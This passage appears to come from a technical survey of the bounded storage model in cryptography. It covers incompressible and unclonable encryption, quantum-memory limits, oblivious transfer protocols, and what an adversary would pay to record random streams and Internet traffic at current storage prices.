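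Disappearing programs exist unconditionally if Eve's quantum memory is limited, but Barhoush and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, still describe the constructions for ordinary memory as only candidates. They use disappearing programs for functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn only one particular fact about a message, such as whether it is spam. No scheme can meet the strongest definition of security for functional encryption if Eve can collect many keys or many ciphertexts. Barhoush and colleagues avoid this problem by making the keys or the ciphertexts disappear. Their scheme with disappearing keys also requires one-way functions.

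### Ciphertexts that Eve can't compress

In *Incompressible Cryptography* (2022), Guan, Wichs and Zhandry built disappearing ciphertexts and signatures without disappearing programs. They used ordinary public-key encryption and ordinary signatures, and proved the schemes secure. Eve may use unlimited working memory while she has the ciphertext. If what she then keeps is much smaller than the ciphertext, she should learn nothing about the message, even if the decryption key leaks later.

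The usual way of encrypting a long message fails this test. Alice encrypts a short seed with Bob's public key, expands the seed into a long pad, and XORs the pad with the message. Eve can keep the encrypted seed and the first few bits of the masked message and throw away the rest. When Bob's secret key leaks, she can read the beginning of the message, even if Alice padded it to make the ciphertext longer.

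Stefan Dziembowski published a simple unconditional solution in 2006 for the case where Alice and Bob share a key. The key consists of an extractor seed and a one-time pad. Alice sends a long random string, followed by the message XORed with both the pad and the extractor's output. The pad protects the message while Eve has the whole ciphertext. Once the key leaks, the pad no longer protects the message, but by then Eve has had to discard too much of the random string to compute the extractor's output. The key has to be as long as the message and can encrypt only one message, so the advantage over an ordinary one-time pad is protection against a later leak.

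In the public-key version, Alice chooses the seed and the pad herself and sends them encrypted with Bob's public key. This version has the same gap as the hybrid schemes for key agreement, because what Eve saves can depend on the encrypted seed. Eve can exploit this if the encryption is fully homomorphic, meaning that anyone can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. She could carry out Bob's last decryption steps on the encrypted seed and save the result, a short encryption of the message.

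Guan and colleagues close the gap by giving Bob's secret key two modes. The key contains a random string $v$, and a flag inside the ciphertext determines whether the key decrypts the short part to a string $s$ or to $s \oplus v$. Alice always uses the first mode for real messages. The second is used only in the proof, where she encrypts a random string $u$. An Eve with limited computing power can't distinguish this ciphertext from a real one. But the real seed and pad are now part of $u \oplus v$, and we can imagine choosing $v$ after Eve has decided what to save, so her choice can't have depended on the seed.

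This construction works with any secure public-key encryption scheme, but like all public-key encryption, it isn't unconditionally secure. The proof assumes that Eve's computing power is limited even after the leak.

The ciphertext is only somewhat longer than Eve's storage capacity plus a multiple of the message length. Alice and Bob need little memory to process it if the message is short. With a gigabit connection, Alice can send about 10 terabytes a day. Eve would have to store that much data for a single message and keep it until the key leaked, perhaps for years.

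Incompressible signatures are simpler. Alice attaches a long random string to her message and signs both with an ordinary signature scheme. Bob checks the signature on everything he received. To replay the message, Eve must reproduce the random string, so she must have stored nearly all of it. This requires only one-way functions, but Eve could forge the ordinary signature if she had unlimited computing power.

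### An adversary who records everyone

A government that monitors a whole population can store far more than one ciphertext, so incompressible encryption as defined so far does not guarantee security against it. In *Multi-Instance Randomness Extraction and Security against Bounded-Storage Mass Surveillance*, Guan, Wichs and Zhandry (2023) consider an Eve who sees all the ciphertexts at once, keeps, say, 1 percent of the total data, and later obtains every user's key.

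Suppose a million people each send a one-gigabyte ciphertext, and Eve can keep 10 terabytes. She can store 10,000 ciphertexts whole and eventually read those messages. With an ordinary cipher, she might instead learn something about every message. If everyone used a one-time pad, she could save the first 1 percent of every ciphertext and later read the beginning of every message. If everyone used fully homomorphic encryption, she could save the encrypted answer to one question about each message, such as whether it insulted the country's leader.

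Guan and colleagues proved that suitable schemes limit her to roughly the 10,000 messages, however she compresses the data. They keep the earlier constructions and change only the extractor. The new extractor has to work when the ciphertexts as a whole have plenty of min-entropy given Eve's stored data, but nobody knows which ones have it. It also has to keep a message secret when Eve can compute the extracted values for all the others. This is difficult because strings that each look random on their own can still determine one another. If all the users' random strings XORed to zero, for example, Eve could compute any one of them from the others.

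The extractor that XORs a random subset of the bits is provably good enough, and so is a more complicated one with a shorter seed. Whether every extractor would work is an open problem.

The shared-key version is unconditionally secure, even if Eve has unlimited computing power from the start. The public-key version needs a secure public-key encryption scheme. In both versions, a user's secret key must grow with the number of messages it protects. Only an idealized random oracle removes this restriction, and a real hash function may not be an adequate substitute, as with the hybrid schemes for key agreement.

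### Unlimited computation after the key leaks

The 2022 public-key scheme leaves open what happens if Eve records a compressed ciphertext today and has unlimited computing power in thirty years. According to Bar-Ilan University's *The Encryption Method That Could Protect Sensitive Information Forever* (2026), two of the university's researchers set out to prove that no scheme could resist this attack, but instead proved that ordinary encryption does if its keys are long enough. The proof is in Yogev and Ben-David's *Incompressible Encryption with Everlasting Security* (2025).

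Suppose Eve compresses a ciphertext into a note of $S$ bits, and an all-powerful computer can later tell from the note which of two messages Alice sent. Then an attacker without such a computer could also break the encryption. He encrypts each of the two messages many times, compresses every ciphertext as Eve would, and counts how often each message produces each of the $2^S$ possible notes. When he intercepts a real ciphertext, he compresses it and looks up which message produces that note more often. This takes somewhat more than $2^S$ steps. If the encryption resists attacks of that length, even an all-powerful computer cannot use the note to tell which message Alice sent.

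Giving that computer Bob's secret key changes nothing, because with unlimited power it can find keys that fit his public key by itself. But Eve's computing power must still be limited while she has the whole ciphertext, or she could decrypt it and save the message. The result therefore depends on a computational assumption during transmission but not afterward.

The drawback is the length of the key. A scheme that resists attacks of $2^S$ steps needs a key of more than $S$ bits, since otherwise an attacker could try every key. If Eve can keep a gigabyte of a message's ciphertext, Bob needs a secret key of more than a gigabyte to protect the message. This reverses the usual situation in the bounded storage model, where the honest parties need much less memory than Eve.

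For the same reason, the result offers little protection for encryption as people use it now. The university's article says that AES, the most widely used cipher, already has some of this security, but acknowledges that it can protect only a limited amount of information. The limit is very low, since even with a 256-bit key, the theorem covers only an Eve who keeps slightly less than 256 bits (32 bytes). In a common mode of AES, Eve can use 32 bytes to save the random starting value and the first block of a ciphertext, then decrypt the first 16 bytes of the message once the key leaks.

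Yogev and Ben-David suspect that the definition of incompressible encryption is too weak. They propose also measuring a scheme by its storage rate, the amount Eve can keep without learning anything divided by the length of the ciphertext. With a strong enough shared-key cipher, they can make this rate a constant fraction, so Eve must keep a fixed share of the ciphertext to learn even a one-bit message. The 2022 public-key scheme comes close to a rate of 1 for short messages, but it does not provide security against unlimited computation after the leak. Whether a scheme can have both is an open question.

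## Limits on quantum memory

Quantum information is much harder to store than ordinary data. *Cryptography in the Bounded Quantum-Storage Model*, first presented by Damgård, Fehr and colleagues in 2005, therefore limits only the number of quantum bits, or qubits, that the adversary can store. The adversary has unlimited computing power and unlimited memory for ordinary bits.

The limit on the adversary's quantum memory applies at a single moment. Before then, the adversary may hold any number of qubits and process them on a quantum computer. At that moment, the adversary must measure all but $m$ of them, which turns the measured ones into ordinary data. Afterward, even the quantum memory is unlimited again. In practice, Alice creates this moment by pausing before her next message. In this section, $m$ is the number of qubits the adversary can keep, and $k$ is the number of qubits in the stream.

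### Measuring in the wrong basis

A single photon can carry one bit in its polarization. In the rectilinear basis, horizontal polarization means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two diagonal directions mean 0 and 1. If Bob measures a photon in the basis Alice used, he reads her bit correctly. If he uses the other basis, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. That measurement also leaves the photon polarized in the direction he found, so he can't recover the original bit by measuring again.

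Bob also can't copy the photon and measure one copy in each basis, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown qubit. Until he knows the basis, he must either measure the photon in a guessed basis or store it.

### Oblivious transfer without quantum memory

Schaffner (2007), in *Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model*, cites proofs by Mayers and by Lo and Chau that oblivious transfer remains impossible even with qubits if neither party has any limits. Quantum key distribution, in which Alice and Bob agree on a key by exchanging qubits, needs no such limits because the two trust each other and can check together for an eavesdropper. In oblivious transfer, Alice has to check on Bob himself, so she can't rely on his help.

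With a limit on Bob's quantum memory, the protocol is short:

1. Alice picks $k$ random bits and one of the two bases. She encodes all the bits in that basis and sends the photons.
2. Bob picks a basis at random and measures every photon as it arrives.
3. After a pause, Alice announces her basis and a random hash function with a one-bit output. She also sends her message bit XORed with the hash of her $k$ bits.
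4. If Bob picked the right basis, he has her string and can remove the hash. Otherwise he has only noise.

Bob receives Alice's message with probability 1/2, and Alice can't tell whether he received it because he never sends her anything. This is Rabin oblivious transfer, which the parties can use to build 1-out-of-2 oblivious transfer, in which Bob chooses which of two messages to receive.

A cheating Bob would like to store all the photons until Alice announces the basis. Damgård and colleagues prove that he gains essentially nothing if he can store only a fixed fraction of them below one half. Their proof imagines that Alice sends one photon from each of $k$ entangled pairs, keeps the other, and measures her photons only after Bob's memory limit has taken effect. Bob can't detect this change. Whatever he has done by then, Alice's result can't be predictable in both bases. For any set $L_+$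 of possible results in the rectilinear basis and any set $L_\times$ in the diagonal basis,

$$\Pr[L_+] + \Pr[L_\times] \le \left(1 + \sqrt{2^{-k}\,|L_+|\,|L_\times|}\right)^2,$$

where each probability assumes that she measures in the corresponding basis.

Let the two sets contain every result with a probability above $2^{-0.49k}$. Each set then has fewer than $2^{0.49k}$ members, so the right-hand side is only slightly more than 1. Alice chose her basis at random, so her result belongs to the relevant set at most about half the time. The rest of the time it has about $0.49k$ bits of min-entropy. Each qubit Bob stores reduces this min-entropy by at most one bit. If Alice sends 10,000 photons and Bob stores 4,000, about 900 bits remain, which is more than enough to hide one message bit. The total error is about $2^{-100}$.

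The random hash function is essential because if Alice instead masked her message with the XOR of all $k$ bits, Bob could always read it without quantum memory. He would measure the photons in pairs, using a joint measurement with four possible results. From each result, he would learn whether the two bits agree if Alice used the rectilinear basis and whether they agree if she used the diagonal one. He would record both answers for every pair, then XOR the answers for the correct basis once she announced it. The same method works against any fixed XOR of the bits.

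Damgård and colleagues build bit commitment in much the same way. Bob sends Alice photons in randomly mixed bases. She commits to 0 by measuring them all in the rectilinear basis, or to 1 by measuring them all in the diagonal basis. She sends nothing until she opens the commitment, when she announces the bit and her results. Bob then checks her results for the photons he sent in the basis for that bit. To change the bit later, Alice would have to store roughly half the photons or more.

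### Comparison with ordinary memory

Honest parties need no quantum memory here, so the quadratic bound doesn't apply. In the classical one-stream protocols, that bound forces them to store at least about $\sqrt m$ bits. To guard against a cheater with twice as much quantum memory, Alice sends twice as many photons. Bob needs ordinary memory for his measurement results, but only one bit per photon.

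The simple protocol assumes perfect equipment. Real light sources sometimes emit two photons instead of one, and a cheating Bob could use the spare photons to find the basis, then measure everything that follows correctly. Damgård and colleagues therefore give a version in which Alice picks a basis for each photon separately and later uses only the photons from one basis. She also sends error-correcting information. If a fraction $\eta$ of her pulses contain extra photons and Bob misreads a fraction $\varphi$ of the bits, the protocol is secure for

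$$\frac{m}{k} < \frac{1-\eta}{4} - \frac{h(\varphi)}{2},$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a coin, as in the quadratic bound. With perfect equipment, a cheater may store up to a quarter of the photons. With 10 percent faulty pulses and 1 percent errors, the limit is 18 percent. At an error rate of 11 percent, nothing is left of the guarantee, even if the source is perfect.

### Storing almost everything

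Mandayam and Wehner (2010), in *Achieving the physical limits of the bounded-storage model*, showed that oblivious transfer can be secure even if Bob can store almost the whole transmission. They replace qubits with particles that have $d$ distinguishable states instead of two, and the two bases with $d + 1$. Any two of these bases are as different as the rectilinear and the diagonal one, so measuring in the wrong basis gives a completely random result. The protocol is secure if the fraction of particles Bob can store is below

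$$\frac{\log_2(d+1) - 1}{\log_2 d}.$$

| States per particle, $d$ | Bases | Fraction Bob may store | Chance that honest Bob picks the right basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 58% | 1 in 3 |
| 16 | 17 | 77% | 1 in 17 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 90% | 1 in 1,025 |

An honest Bob learns only the values for which he picked the right basis. The parties then use interactive hashing to turn these values into oblivious transfer, as in the classical protocols. As the last column shows, a high limit means that Bob gets nothing useful from most of the particles. Mandayam and Wehner, who were interested in what physics permits, add that large values of $d$ would make the experiment much harder and that the error then falls very slowly as Alice sends more particles.

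### Noisy storage and experiments

A real quantum memory is more likely to be unreliable than small. In the noisy-storage model, Bob may store any number of qubits, but his memory damages them during the pause. The memory's capacity is the number of ordinary bits that each stored qubit can reliably carry. According to Mandayam and Wehner, earlier work had established security for the two-basis protocol whenever the capacity times the fraction of qubits Bob can store is below one half. If his memory can store every qubit but replaces one in four with a random one, its capacity is 0.46 bits per qubit, so the protocol is still secure.

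A coil of optical fiber is the simplest such memory. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass in a millisecond, and good fiber loses half the light every 15 kilometers, so about one photon in 10,000 is left after a millisecond. But an honest Bob also loses photons in transit, and a cheater could falsely claim that the photons he failed to store were lost this way. The protocol therefore has to limit how many losses Alice accepts.

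Physicists have run such protocols in the laboratory. In 2012 Ng and colleagues demonstrated bit commitment in the noisy-storage model with polarization-entangled photon pairs. In 2014 Erven and colleagues demonstrated oblivious transfer with a modified quantum key distribution system. Their security analysis accounted for the measured error rates and the limited number of photons. They transferred a random string of 1,366 bits in about three minutes, which is slow, but the classical many-round protocol would need years to send a single stream.

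### Programs that run once

*Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (Barhoush and Salvail, 2025) uses oblivious transfer to build one-time programs, which a user can run only once, on an input of their choice. Ordinary software can't have this property, because anyone can copy it. Earlier designs needed special hardware that held two secrets, revealed one, and destroyed the other. Barhoush and Salvail replace this hardware with a stream of photons.

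Here Alice and Bob share a key. As with the disappearing programs of the previous section, Alice can encrypt a message by sending a program that outputs the message only if the input is the key. Eve gets only one guess, and if the key leaks later, she can't run the program again.

This basic version fails if Eve can tamper with ciphertexts and see whether Bob accepts them. She could alter the program to reject every input that starts with 0. If Bob then fails to decrypt, she knows the first bit of his key, and she can find the other bits in the same way. Barhoush and Salvail prevent this with two linked programs. The first produces a random value that Bob needs for the second, and the second checks that Eve has not replaced the first.

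Honest users need no quantum memory for the one-time programs, shared-key encryption and message authentication. These schemes are secure against an adversary with a quantum memory of any fixed size if the transmission is long enough. Barhoush and Salvail say that equipment for quantum key distribution could run them, although the most common light sources would require Bob to report which pulses he received.

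Public-key encryption and signatures are harder because the public key has to consist of qubits and many people need a copy. If Eve could process one copy at a time, she could reuse the same small memory and gradually learn the whole key. Barhoush and Salvail therefore attach some qubits to each copy that a user must keep until Alice makes an announcement at a fixed time. Eve can keep these qubits for only a limited number of copies. Honest users now need some quantum memory too, which Barhoush and Salvail prove is unavoidable in any scheme with unlimited copies of the public key. If an honest user needs $n$ qubits, Eve needs roughly $e^{\sqrt n}$ to break the scheme, which, ignoring constants, is nearly 500 million qubits when $n = 400$.

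### Classical schemes against an Eve with qubits

In the classical ciphers, Alice and Bob use ordinary bits, but Eve might store what she learns about the stream in qubits. This could help her even though, by a theorem of Alexander Holevo, $m$ qubits can't reliably carry more than $m$ ordinary bits. She can delay her measurement until the key leaks and then choose the measurement that reveals most about the bits she wants. The classical proofs don't cover this attack, because they treat her memory as a fixed piece of data.

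König and Terhal, in *The Bounded Storage Model in The Presence of a Quantum Adversary*, proved that if the extractor outputs a single bit, Eve can do nearly as well by making one general-purpose measurement before she learns the key as by waiting to measure until afterward. If the extractor has error $\varepsilon$ in the classical setting, its error against a quantum memory is at most $3\sqrt\varepsilon$, provided Eve is equally unlikely to guess the whole stream in both settings. An error of $2^{-200}$ thus becomes at most $3 \cdot 2^{-100}$.

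For a longer pad, König and Terhal use a separate seed for every bit, which makes the key longer than the pad, as in Aumann and colleagues' scheme. They show that the parties can reuse the seeds on each of many independent blocks of the stream, so the total pad can still be much longer than the key.

König and Renner (2007) removed most of this overhead in *Sampling of min-entropy relative to quantum knowledge* by proving that a random sample of the stream keeps its proportional share of min-entropy even when Eve's information is quantum. Sampling the stream and hashing the sample, as Cachin and Maurer do, is therefore secure against quantum memory too. *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015) describes an extractor by Luca Trevisan that is also secure against quantum memory and needs a much shorter seed than ordinary hashing.

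Some extractors, however, are not secure against quantum memory. *Exponential separation for one-way quantum communication complexity, with applications to cryptography*, by Gavinsky, Kempe and colleagues, gives an example. The key divides some of the stream's $k$ positions into pairs, and each pad bit is the XOR of the two bits in a pair. As in the birthday problem, Eve needs on the order of $\sqrt k$ bits of ordinary memory before she is likely to have both bits of any pair, but about $\log_2 k$ qubits of quantum memory are enough to break the extractor.

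Eve prepares a superposition of all the positions in the stream, each with a plus sign, and flips a position's sign when the bit that arrives there is 1. For the stream 1011, the signs become −, +, −, −, and two qubits hold all four positions. Suppose the key later pairs position 1 with 3 and position 2 with 4. Eve measures which pair her qubits are in, without measuring which member of the pair. If she finds the second pair, she makes a final measurement and learns that the signs differ, so the XOR of the two bits is 1. She learns only one pad bit and can't choose which, but the pad no longer looks random to her.

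If the stream has $10^{12}$ bits and the key pairs up half the positions, the adversary needs about 40 qubits instead of roughly a million bits, and the attack works half the time. The extractor is impractical because, as Gavinsky and colleagues acknowledge, its key is longer than its pad and it tolerates little memory even in the classical setting. But the example proves that security against ordinary memory does not guarantee security against the same number of qubits, or even exponentially fewer.

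Limiting the number of qubits an adversary can store may not be enough to guarantee security either. *Exponential Advantage of Multipartite Entanglement over Quantum Communication* (2026) extends the example to an extractor that combines two independent streams. An adversary can break it with about $\log k$ qubits of storage for each stream if the storage devices shared entanglement beforehand, but would need exponentially more storage without entanglement.

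### How good quantum memories are

In their original paper, Damgård and colleagues called storing even one qubit for more than a fraction of a second a formidable challenge. That is no longer true. In 2021 physicists at Tsinghua University reported a single trapped ion with an estimated coherence time of over an hour. In 2025 a group at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atoms with a coherence time of about 13 seconds. A short pause alone therefore does not rule out quantum storage.

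It is still reasonable to assume a limit on the number of qubits a cheater can store. If Alice sends a million photons, a cheater with 6,100 perfect qubits could keep 0.6 percent of them, far below every limit above. He would also have to transfer each photon's state into an atom as it arrived, which is a separate problem from keeping atoms coherent. Barhoush and Salvail expect quantum memory to remain very expensive and small for the foreseeable future.

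Large quantum computers need many reliable, long-lived qubits, so progress toward them weakens the assumption that an adversary's quantum memory is limited. Alice can respond by sending more photons. A better memory developed later does not help an adversary attack transmissions that have already ended, because the photons no longer exist.

Badly designed classical extractors are more vulnerable, since the attack on the paired positions needs only about 40 qubits, and machines with more qubits than that already exist. But Eve would have to update the superposition for each of the $10^{12}$ bits with almost no errors, which requires far better error correction than any machine had in 2025.

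### Unclonable encryption

Unclonable encryption gives a guarantee that doesn't assume a limit on anyone's memory. An adversary intercepts a quantum ciphertext and divides it in any way between two accomplices, who can't communicate afterward. Both then learn the key. The scheme is secure if their chance of both recovering the message is barely higher than if they guessed. For a one-bit message, they can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance.

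Encoding the bit in one of two bases is not enough, because both accomplices can then be right about 85 percent of the time, according to *Uncloneable Encryption from Decoupling* (2025). To achieve this, the adversary measures the photon in a basis halfway between the two and tells both accomplices the result.

*The uncloneable bit exists* (2026) proved in March that secure unclonable encryption of one bit is possible without any computational assumption, but encryption and decryption took exponential time. In July Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, gave an efficient scheme. For each of $q$ qubits, the key specifies one of three bases or tells Bob to ignore the qubit. Alice chooses random bits for the qubits that count, so that their XOR is the message, and fills the others with noise. Bob measures the qubits that count and XORs the results. The chance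 that two accomplices are both right is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2^q}{4^q - 1}}.$$

With 10 qubits, this is 51.6 percent, and with 200 it exceeds one half by only about $2^{-101}$. No scheme with perfect decryption and ciphertexts of the same length can reduce this excess by more than a constant factor. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say New Quantum Encryption Method Can’t Be Copied*, the researchers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with the construction and the main ideas of the proof. The proof assistant Lean has checked the security proof. Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026) soon extended the result to messages of any length in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*. Each key still works only once, and they note that a scheme with reusable keys can be only computationally secure.

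Unclonable encryption prevents Eve from reading a message that also reaches Bob intact. If Bob is certain to decrypt a one-bit message correctly, Eve's chance of being right can't exceed the bound above, however much she has stored. This guarantee is different from everlasting security, because Eve can still read the message if she intercepts the whole ciphertext, stores it, and learns the key 20 years later. A limit on her quantum memory would prevent that.

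## What it costs to record the stream

The classical ciphers in the traditional version of the model need a random stream longer than Eve can afford to store. In their 1997 examples, Cachin and Maurer assumed she could store 100 terabytes for the cipher and half a petabyte for key agreement. They considered storage systems of hundreds of terabytes a major investment that a government could make, but today a private person could afford either amount.

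### The 1997 examples at today's prices

A 20-terabyte retail disk cost $549.99 in November 2026, according to *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026). In August, a 30-terabyte data-center disk cost $1,216 and a flash drive of the same size cost $22,600, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. The August figures come from VDURA, which sells systems combining disks and flash.

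Magnetic tape is much cheaper. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, found twenty cartridges of LTO-9, a standard format, for $1,889.71. Eve can store 18 terabytes of random bits on each cartridge, at $5.25 per terabyte. The manufacturer labels each cartridge 45 terabytes because it assumes that the data will compress, which random bits don't. Eve could also rent space in a cloud archive for about $12 per terabyte per year.

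| Storage | Price per terabyte | 100 terabytes | Half a petabyte | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, cartridges only | $5.25 | $525 | $2,600 | 190 exabytes |
| Cloud archive, for one year | $12.16 | $1,200 | $6,100 | 82 exabytes |
| Retail disk | $27.50 | $2,750 | $14,000 | 36 exabytes |
| Data-center disk | $41 | $4,100 | $20,000 | 25 exabytes |
| Data-center flash | $753 | $75,000 | $377,000 | 1.3 exabytes |

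Eve could also record the whole stream. The satellite broadcast in the first example comes to about 190 terabytes, which fits on ten retail disks costing $5,500 in total. The system is still sound in principle, but the stream would now have to be far longer.

### The price of recording the Internet

Blanco-Romero and colleagues studied the cost of storage for a much larger adversary. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the adversary records encrypted traffic today and waits for a quantum computer that can recover the keys. The researchers reproduced the attack on four common encryption protocols. They altered the software to log the private keys that a quantum computer would find, then confirmed that these keys were enough to decrypt all the recorded traffic.

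The measured number of bytes the adversary has to keep for each byte of message depends on the size of the transfer. For very short messages, the data that set up the connection can take up several times as much space as the message. For large transfers the ratio is close to 1, so the cost of a big archive is about the volume of traffic multiplied by the price of storage.

The traffic estimate of 8.8 zettabytes (8,800 exabytes) for 2025 comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) breaks it down into 7.3 zettabytes over fixed connections and 1.5 over mobile ones. The estimate counts only end users' traffic, so it excludes traffic between data centers.

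At $12.16 per terabyte, storing 1 percent of that traffic for a year costs $1.1 billion, and storing all of it costs $107 billion. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested the smaller figure in 10,000 simulations, varying the price by up to 30 percent and also varying the size of the connections. The cost stayed at around $1 billion a year. They did not include the cost of intercepting the traffic.

The study uses the list price of Amazon's cheapest archive, which AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* gives as $0.00099 per gigabyte per month. That is $12.16 a year for 1,024 gigabytes or $11.88 for 1,000. The study applies the higher figure to terabytes of 1,000 gigabytes, so it overstates the cost by about 2 percent. Retrieving data takes 12 to 48 hours, which would hardly matter to Eve if she had waited years for a key. The price is plausible given the cost of hardware, since a data-center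 disk that lasts five years costs about $8 per terabyte per year before electricity, staff and spare copies.

But renting is a poor choice for a long-term archive. Suppose the adversary records 88 exabytes every year for ten years. She has to keep the first year's data for ten years, the second year's for nine, and so on, which adds up to 55 years of rent on 88 exabytes. At a constant price, that rent comes to $59 billion. Blank tape for all 880 exabytes would cost $4.6 billion, although she would also need drives and buildings.

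Alice and Bob can't use the Internet's existing encrypted traffic as their random stream, because Eve could compress it. Ordinary ciphertext contains no more entropy than the message and a short key, so with unlimited computing power she could decrypt it and compress the result. If a million people stream the same film, she has to store it only once. Blanco-Romero and colleagues say that entropy makes ciphertext impossible to compress, but this step in their argument does not carry over to the bounded storage model, because only an adversary's limited computing power prevents the compression.

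### Storage has become more expensive

In 1997 disk storage cost roughly $100,000 per terabyte. Rabin assumed $1,000 per terabyte in 2005 when he calculated the cost of recording his satellites. Kretzschmar paid $18 per terabyte for external disks in 2018, $14.29 in 2021 and $12.50 in 2024, according to the receipts. The decline slowed well before it ended, and the same 20-terabyte disk now costs more than twice as much as it did in 2024.

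Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, attributes the increase to demand from AI data centers and warns that disruptions to helium supplies could make it worse. According to VDURA's figures, the price of the data-center disk rose from $495 to $1,216 within about a year, and that of the flash drive from $3,460 to $22,600. Amazon's archive still costs the same as when it opened, according to StorageNewsletter's *AWS S3 Glacier Deep Archive Storage Class* (2019). Blanco-Romero and colleagues report that tape prices have not risen comparably.

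A very large buyer would also be limited by supply. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Seagate's October earnings call, reports that the company shipped 220 exabytes of disk storage in one quarter and has committed most of its data-center capacity through 2028. Its main competitor, Western Digital, shipped 204 exabytes in a quarter of 2025, according to an *Earnings call transcript*. At those rates, the two companies ship about 1,700 exabytes a year. Recording all end-user traffic would take more than five times that, so nobody could buy all the storage priced in the $107 billion estimate.

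Tape is even scarcer. The companies behind the LTO format reported shipping 176.5 exabytes in 2024, but they count each cartridge at its compressed capacity. Random data doesn't compress, so those cartridges could hold only about 71 exabytes of it.

### Faster links

Cachin and Maurer's system depends on the gap between transmission speed and storage capacity, and they expected impressive progress in both. Communications satellites at the time carried 1 to 10 gigabits per second. An experimental optical network had a capacity of 1 terabit per second, and its operators had demonstrated 130 gigabits per second.

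In 2025 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology reported sending 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 kilometers through a single 19-core fiber, almost 8,000 times the rate demonstrated in the 1990s. The price of a terabyte on disk has fallen by a factor of about 3,600.

So the speed of the fastest links has grown roughly as much as the price of storage has fallen. At 1997 prices, enough disks to store one day of the 130-gigabit link would have cost about $140 million. One day of the petabit link fills 11 exabytes, or $300 million worth of retail disks. But a sender who still used a 10-gigabit satellite would have lost nearly all protection, because the price of enough disks to store a day of its output has fallen from $11 million in 1997 to about $3,000 now.

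Working networks are much slower than the laboratory record. DE-CIX operates exchanges where Internet providers pass traffic to each other, including the largest in Europe. Brandspur's *Global Internet Traffic Reaches 79 Exabytes In 2025* (2026) reports that traffic across DE-CIX's exchanges worldwide peaked at 27 terabits per second.

### An adversary with a billion dollars a year

If Eve spends $1 billion a year at the archive price of $12.16 per terabyte, she can store 82 exabytes, or $m = 6.6 \cdot 10^{20}$ bits. This is slightly more than the 79 exabytes that passed through DE-CIX's exchanges in 2025, according to the company's *Global data traffic volume hits record-breaking 79 exabytes at Internet Exchanges* (2026).

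To leave a margin, Alice sends twice as much, so $k = 1.3 \cdot 10^{21}$ bits. At 1 terabit per second this takes

$$\frac{1.3 \cdot 10^{21}}{10^{12}} = 1.3 \cdot 10^9 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 42 years.

| Speed | Comparable to | Time to send 165 exabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 gigabits per second | The channel in Cachin and Maurer's key agreement example | 1,040 years |
| 1 terabit per second | The full capacity of the 1990s optical network | 42 years |
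| 27 terabits per second | All DE-CIX exchanges at their peak | 18 months |
| 1 petabit per second | The 2025 laboratory record | 15 days |

In theory, a stream only 10 percent longer than Eve's memory is enough, and broadcasting it at a petabit per second would take 8 days. Alice and Bob would then have to save about eleven bits of the stream for every bit of pad, instead of two. If they had underestimated Eve's storage by 10 percent, they would have no security guarantee.

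A worse problem for the slower links than the waiting time is that Eve can keep buying memory over the 42 years, while the calculation treats it as fixed. A terabit link delivers 3.9 exabytes a year, which fits on $21 million worth of tape, so she could record everything for about 2 percent of her budget. If she spent the whole billion on tape every year, the link would have to run faster than 48 terabits per second to outpace her purchases. In a long transmission, the limit that matters is therefore how fast she can acquire storage.

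At a petabit per second, the adversary has no time to buy storage once the stream starts, but she may have bought it in advance. Blank tape for the entire 165 exabytes would cost about $860 million, less than one year's rent for half as much cloud storage. That much tape would eliminate Alice's margin of two.

Eve would still have to collect more than two years of the world's LTO production in advance. She would also need more than 300,000 drives running at once to capture the whole stream, because an LTO-9 drive records only about 400 megabytes per second. Cachin and Maurer pointed out that the adversary needs high bandwidth all the way from the channel to the storage, and a price per terabyte does not include this. Alice can't count on these obstacles, though, so a careful estimate of $m$ would start from the price of tape and what Eve could have stockpiled.

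### What limits Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob need little memory of their own. If they share a key and want a one-megabyte pad, they have to save only a little over two megabytes of the 165-exabyte stream. The shortest possible key grows with the logarithm of Eve's memory, so it is only 19 bits longer against the billion-dollar Eve than against an Eve with a petabit of memory.

Key agreement without a shared secret needs more memory, because what Alice and Bob must store grows with the square root of Eve's memory. For a 128-bit key, the quadratic bound requires them to store at least 36 gigabytes each. Cachin and Maurer's protocol, with the 13 million common bits of their example, takes about 16 terabytes each, which each could store on a single $550 disk.

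Alice and Bob's main difficulties are bandwidth and randomness. They need a link that runs at the laboratory record speed and carries nothing else for 15 days. They also need a source that produces a petabit of fresh random bits every second. In 2023 physicists reported a chip-based quantum random-number generator that produced 100 gigabits per second, so Alice would need 10,000 of them. She can't use a pseudorandom generator instead, because Eve could store its seed.

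Cachin and Maurer recognized that generating the random bits might cost more than sending them. They proposed sharing the expense, since any number of pairs of people can use the same broadcast, with each pair picking its own positions.

### The linear margin

Doubling the stream only doubles Eve's storage bill, and it also doubles Alice's transmission time. With an ordinary cipher, one more key bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for Alice. Going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key multiplies the work of trying every key by $2^{128}$. If Eve has $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion, Alice has to send ten times as much data, which takes five months at a petabit per second. Cachin and Maurer called this a drawback of their system.

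Blanco-Romero and colleagues recommend changing keys more often rather than padding traffic with useless bytes to make harvested archives bigger. The sender pays to transmit every byte of padding, while the adversary stores it at low cost. Each new key adds only 2 or 3 kilobytes of traffic and forces the adversary to run another quantum computation.

A random broadcast has one advantage over padding because the ciphertext comes after the stream, so Eve must pay to record the stream before she knows whether anyone will use it for a message worth reading. But if the broadcast serves many people, the same recording can help her attack more messages.

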